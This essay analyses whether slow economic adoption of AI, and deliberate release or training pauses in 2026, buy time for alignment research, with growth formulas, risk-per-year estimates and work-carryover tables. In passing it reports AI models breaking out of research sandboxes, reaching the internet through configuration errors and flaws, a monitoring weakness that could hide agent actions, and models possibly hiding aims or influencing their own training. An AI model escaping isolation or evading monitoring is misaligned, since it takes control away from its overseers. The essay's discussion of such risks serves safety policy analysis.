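Some people expect the market to take care of alignment, because nobody profits from an AI they can't control. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) discusses this as one reason AI might not transform the economy quickly. If developers can't get AI to do what people want reliably, it may not be in anyone's interest to use it on a large scale, even if it looks impressive in the laboratory. The lag would then last until the alignment work was done.

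In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model it had trained to follow instructions, to those of the original GPT-3, which was 100 times larger. The extra training used less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3 had. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to do this training because customers could see the improvement in the answers.

But distrust rarely keeps AI out of a business altogether. More often people keep control of certain tasks and give the rest to AI. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much output could still grow. In a simplified form, their formula is:

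**increase in output = (1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))**

Here *f* is the share of tasks that stay with people, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If tasks can't make up for each other at all, *σ* is zero and the formula becomes Amdahl's law with an unlimited speed-up. The formula assumes that AI does its tasks almost for free and that the people it replaces move to the remaining tasks.

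Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case with two pessimistic assumptions, that people keep 25% of tasks because they don't trust AI with them and that *σ* is about one third. Output would still become eight times as large, which would take about eight years at 30% growth a year, their threshold for explosive growth. If adoption took longer, average growth would stay below that threshold. They judge it unlikely that alignment problems will prevent explosive growth.

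Even in the calculation's pessimistic case, AI does three quarters of all tasks, so the economy would depend on AI long before anyone had solved alignment. Leaving the most important decisions to people might be safer, but only if they could still understand what they were deciding.

A deeper problem is that firms can only act on what they believe about an AI. In the exchange with Barnett about AI chief executives, a critic distinguished whether an AI could do the job by a certain date from whether people would believe it could. The critic counted an AI as doing the job well even if it later turned on the owners, provided it ran the company well until then. Barnett replied that he was talking about belief, although he also thought an AI could perhaps do something that looked very similar to a chief executive's work within five years.

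Barnett and his critic largely agreed in the end, because firms can be slow to trust an AI and still be wrong when they do. Suppose two companies sell AI managers with equally good records over three years. One company spent an extra year and a lot of money checking its AI for hidden aims, so it charges more. A buyer who compares the records can't see what the checking achieved, and so has a reason to choose the cheaper product. Competition would then reward developers for making AI look aligned and penalise the one that did the extra checking.

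Buyers may not insist that an AI even appear well behaved if they think little is at stake. AI Futures Project describes a careless release in which a website's AI called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and the project says millions of people kept trusting it to answer factual questions. A bank would probably be less forgiving, but after this episode it is hard to argue that one frightening failure would stop adoption until the developer had fixed the cause.

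Commercial pressure will probably lead companies to fund a lot of useful work on reliability during the lag, but they probably won't pay to look for hidden aims in AI systems unless regulators, insurers or well-informed customers demand it.

### What a year of research is worth

If the lag gives researchers extra years, its value for alignment depends on how much each year reduces the risk. In one of the few numerical estimates, McAleese writes that each year of alignment research would reduce the existential risk from AI "by approximately 1% on average". By existential risk he means the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

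McAleese first estimated how likely such a disaster would have been if someone had created superintelligence in 2022. He thought the risk could be 90% or more with no alignment research. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from AI this century at 10%, assuming people would make a serious effort to reduce it. Since researchers had done some work by 2022 but not much, McAleese chose a figure in between, 50%. He then guessed that solving alignment would take about 50 years of steady progress.

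The 1% must therefore mean one percentage point. To fall from 50% to almost zero in 50 years, the risk must drop to 49% in the first year, then to 48%, and so on. If each year removed only 1% of the remaining risk, the risk would still be about 30% after 50 years.

McAleese gives reasons why progress might not be steady. Researchers may solve the easiest problems first, which would make later years less productive. But the field may also attract more people, and its experiments should become more relevant as AI gets closer to the systems that matter. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel out, though he offers no data.

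He calls his numbers very uncertain but argues that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough to compare a year of alignment research with the risk from things like asteroids and nuclear war, which he puts at about 0.003% a year in total. Even if his estimate for the research is ten times too high, a year of it would still reduce the risk by far more than 0.003%.

The same uncertainty makes the estimate nearly useless for judging the lag. On his central figure, six years of research would reduce the risk by 6 percentage points. If the true figure is ten times smaller, they would reduce it by 0.6 points, and if it is ten times larger, they would eliminate the whole 50% in five years. His estimate also concerns the years before superintelligence exists. A year of research during the lag could reduce the risk by more, because researchers would have a highly capable system to help them,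 or by much less if that system was already dangerous.

### How much work carries over to the next system

The value of a year also depends on what happens when a new system arrives. Suppose researchers do 100 units of alignment work a year, and developers replace the system at the start of every year. Some of the earlier work still applies to each new system and the rest becomes obsolete. If a share *c* carries over each time, the amount that still counts after *n* years is:

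**useful work = 100 × (1 − cⁿ) ÷ (1 − c)**

| Years of work | Everything carries over | 90% carries over | Half carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 190 | 150 |
| 3 | 300 | 271 | 175 |
| 6 | 600 | 469 | 197 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 718 | 200 |

After six years, researchers have done 600 units of work in every column. If 90% of the work carries over each time, about 469 units still count. If 50% carries over, only about 197 units count, and six more years would add only about three. If aligning a system took 250 units, researchers would have enough in the third year with 90% carryover, but would never have enough with 50%, however slowly the economy adopted AI.

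The table also shows what would happen if AI sped up research. If AI doubled the pace of both alignment research and new systems, researchers would still do 100 units of work on each system, but there would be twelve systems in six years. The last row would then apply, with 718 units if 90% of the work carries over and 200 if half does. If new systems arrived twice as often but alignment research didn't speed up at all, those figures would fall to 359 and 100.

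Nobody has measured how much alignment work carries over to later models, and the share surely differs between kinds of work. Chen and colleagues found that their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is encouraging. But they didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer might well do before releasing a new model. OpenAI says that lessons from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for later ones.

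Automated research could raise the share of alignment work that can be done before wide adoption by making old work easier to repeat. If Claude can look for ways to fix a known fault in two days, last year's method doesn't have to work on this year's model, because researchers can search for a new one. The tests still have to remain valid, though, and Chen and colleagues note that people have to revise benchmarks as models become more capable.

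Findings could also suddenly stop carrying over to new systems. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new system that learns to influence its own training. Every earlier study that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once. A finding that one system has no hidden aims may be especially unlikely to carry over, since its successor could be the first able to hide them.

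## Delaying release or development on purpose

If each new system makes some alignment research obsolete, one remedy is to delay the next system. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced delays for safety reasons. Whether a delay gives alignment researchers more time depends on what the company stops.

Nobody chooses the delay caused by slow adoption, and the developer can continue its research in the meantime. A developer can also delay access on purpose by withholding a finished model from the public or releasing it in stages, starting with a few trusted users. Outsiders then have to wait, but the developer can still use the model internally. Only a pause in development, which stops training or internal use, delays the next model.

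| Delay | What has to wait | What can continue | Does it delay the successor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Economic integration | Release, internal deployment, training | No, unless the developer runs short of money |
| Withheld or staged release | Use by outsiders | Internal deployment, training | No, with the same exception |
| Pause in development | Training, internal deployment or both | Whatever the pause doesn't cover | Yes, by an amount that depends on what it covers |

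In the earlier example, a system exists in 2028 and a more dangerous successor arrives in 2030. If the developer withholds the first system from the public until 2031, usable time is still two years, because the successor still arrives in 2030. If the developer stops all work on the successor for a year, usable time rises to three years, provided nobody else builds something equally dangerous first.

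Withholding a model can still prevent harm by keeping it away from people who would misuse it. If defenders get access first, they can also fix flaws in their software before attackers start looking for them.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

| Case | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | General release | February to June | Development of new models |
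| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Its release and parts of its training | About four weeks from 7 August | Work that met stricter security rules |
| August pause (OpenAI) | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs |
| September pause (OpenAI) | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Security testing |
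| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Public release | Open-ended | Training of frontier models, from 1 October |
| Next Claude model (Anthropic) | Pretraining | At least six weeks, from November | Smaller experiments, product releases |

Anthropic ended the wait for Mythos on 9 June by releasing Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that holding Mythos back had probably cost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But there is no sign that the wait slowed Anthropic's research. All four months fall within the period when METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before.

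OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model and partly paused its development. On 7 August it said Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had suitable safeguards, and had voluntarily told the White House. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rollout began two days later, but at first only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities.

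OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Sol tried to break into the surrounding computers in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The delay doesn't account for all of the improvement, since OpenAI says several long-running projects contributed to it. The second test is based on a failure that OpenAI had already studied, so it is weak evidence about failures nobody has seen.

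The August pause covered more than Astra. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks. The largest planned run was delayed until 28 August.

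OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious action being discovered. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

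This pause favoured alignment work in two ways. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the more secure computers first, so that it could restart before other work. The new monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model runs it covers. The monitoring continues after the pause, so over a year it could slow research more than the two-week pause did.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI at first. In mid-August it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by the end of the month, it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

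OpenAI's stricter security didn't prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped internal use of its frontier models as well as reinforcement learning. Of these cases, this one came closest to stopping the loop in which each model helps build the next. OpenAI resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

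During those 11 days, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and used them to escape their isolation, move between systems and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. OpenAI says it fixed what the agents found. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published.

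These repairs are valuable because they make it harder for a misaligned system to escape, but they don't make the system better aligned. Eleven days is also too short for most alignment research.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that the company's researchers had raised concerns and OpenAI wanted to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Training of frontier models resumed three days later, so OpenAI's researchers could already work on later systems while customers waited for GPT-6.1 Astra.

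Anthropic's largest delay was to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the main aims were to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights from theft.

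UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The reassignments could matter more than the six-week pause, because if the engineers stay in their new jobs, safety research will have more people and capabilities research fewer after training restarts.

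### How much time a pause adds

A six-week delay to a training run delays dangerous AI by less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's delay. His median estimate is that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, so the large run can use six more weeks of discoveries when it starts.

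Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making later models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests that the law should require every leading developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model, so they don't lose the whole period. The time lost with each new model is roughly:

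**time lost = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)**

If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it was with the old one, waiting 14 days to use it sets research back about 4.7 days. Six such models in a row would set it back 28 days. The rule slows research more when a new model brings a larger speed-up.

Lifland predicts that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic applied it throughout a period of rapid improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60-to-90-day wait, he predicts delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These figures assume that the longer rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. They are medians of very wide ranges and come from an organisation that wants a much longer pause.

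*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei describes his six-week delay as "very substantial". He compares it with the gap between competitors, while Lifland compares it with the time until dangerous AI exists, so both can be right. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead, so a company could give up a third of its lead and add only three days for alignment work.

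### How long one developer can wait

When the leading developer pauses, the others keep going. If they don't slow down too, the pause can delay the first dangerous system only until one of them catches up:

**longest possible delay to the first dangerous system = the shorter of (the pause, the leader's lead)**

If a developer has a four-month lead, a one-month pause adds at most one month for alignment work. A one-year pause adds at most four months, because a competitor, possibly a less careful one, is ahead for the other eight.

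By recent estimates, the lead is short. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put open models, whose weights anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found in July that two open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

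Withholding a model also helps only until an open model can do the same things. After that, an attacker can download the open model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. On these figures, withholding a model with dangerous hacking skills gives defenders a head start of perhaps four to seven months. That is enough time to repair a lot of software, though probably not enough to replace a hospital's old computers.

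The lead might be longer than such comparisons suggest. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks Amodei understates America's advantage, especially if China had to push the frontier forward itself. A follower can copy methods that already work, but once it catches up it has to find new ones. The length of the lead also depends partly on the leader's security, because a competitor that steals a model's weights catches up at once. Protecting the weights is therefore a sensible use of a pause.

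A leading company that may soon build an extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI has to decide what to do with it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, calls this the deployment problem. He compares the developers to people racing through a minefield where a single mine could endanger all of them. A careful developer has to move fast enough that other people's AI can't overpower it, but slowly enough not to cause a disaster itself.

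Karnofsky says that, in principle, the developer should deploy its system when waiting is riskier than deploying. Both risks are hard to estimate, and a developer will easily persuade itself that its system is safer than everyone else's. He therefore wants careful developers to use a lead for more than alignment work. They could demonstrate the dangers to other companies, agree with them not to race, help governments detect reckless projects, and use AI they trust to defend against AI they don't trust. Karnofsky doesn't expect ordinary commercial incentives to produce much of this.

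In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. This makes sense for a company with a small lead. But every developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

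Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its pretraining anyway. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but outsiders planning alignment research can't count on a pause that depends on what the company decides at the time.

### Proposals for slowing down together

By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people who work at the leading AI companies had asked for more by signing the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy.

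In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment work. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks well enough to be worth studying. He compares trying to learn about alignment from them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says today's models can teach researchers a great deal.

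Amodei's argument is close to the original one about the lag, except that he wants to create time for alignment work by slowing development instead of relying on slow adoption.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of his essay.

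But endorsing a slower pace did not commit anyone to slowing down. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that in September Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own, and evaluators can watch a company without slowing it down. The second step needs the US government to exempt competitors from antitrust law so that they can discuss limits. For the third, Amodei suggests a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares this limit to the treaties that restricted American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and considers it only just possible.

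In November, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would include the longer waiting period, require testing, and let the government block dangerous models before release or during training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

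The AI Futures Project proposed a far longer delay in July 2026, with a plan to put off superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* describes the proposal, in which the United States and China would make a verified agreement that has several companies in several countries approach superintelligence slowly instead of racing in secret. Developers would publish everything except their models' weights so outsiders could check their work. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, said the final stage should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

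In December, Lifland said the project would first have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

Amodei considers pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His main disagreement with Lifland is over how long alignment will take. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and thinks many years of slower progress are necessary. The American lead over China is much too short to allow such a long slowdown.

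The lead over Chinese models may also be too short for Amodei's plan. He hopes for an extra year or two, but puts the lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. To get the rest, the United States would need either China's agreement or a longer lead. Amodei wants a longer lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* says he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with measures against theft and against training new models on the answers of existing ones without permission. These restrictions could make an agreement harder to reach, since China would have to accept limits while it is behind.

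### Lost benefits, enforcement and politics

A slower pace also delays AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce risk to be justified. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. Even if AI could have saved all of them, which is far too optimistic, a one-year delay would save more people alive today than it let die if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. McAleese's guess, which is very uncertain, is that each year of alignment research cuts the risk by one percentage point, only slightly more than this threshold. Anyone who also values future generations would accept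 a delay for a much smaller reduction. Under either view, a year's delay is hard to justify if nobody does useful safety work during it.

Enforcement is difficult even within one company. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one. The company's stock-market prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, before Amodei's essay, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. This is decent evidence that the delay is real, but not that it lasts as long as Anthropic says or that the work is going well. The 14-day wait is harder to check because it exempts alignment and security research, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides what counts as exempt. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful.

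Embedded evaluators could check some of this, but thezvi writes that companies haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could write an acceptable risk report without changing how it works. An international agreement would be even harder to check, since each government would have to detect secret training in the other's country.

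The US government has so far refused to impose a slowdown. In late September President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six technology companies signed that month, supports outside checks on developers, but it is voluntary. The White House has also set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help build trust but doesn't limit which models either country may train.

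This could change, as Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions. But Amodei warned in September that laws take time while AI advances quickly. At its recent pace, Anthropic would train about nine new models before a bill that took a year to pass came into force.
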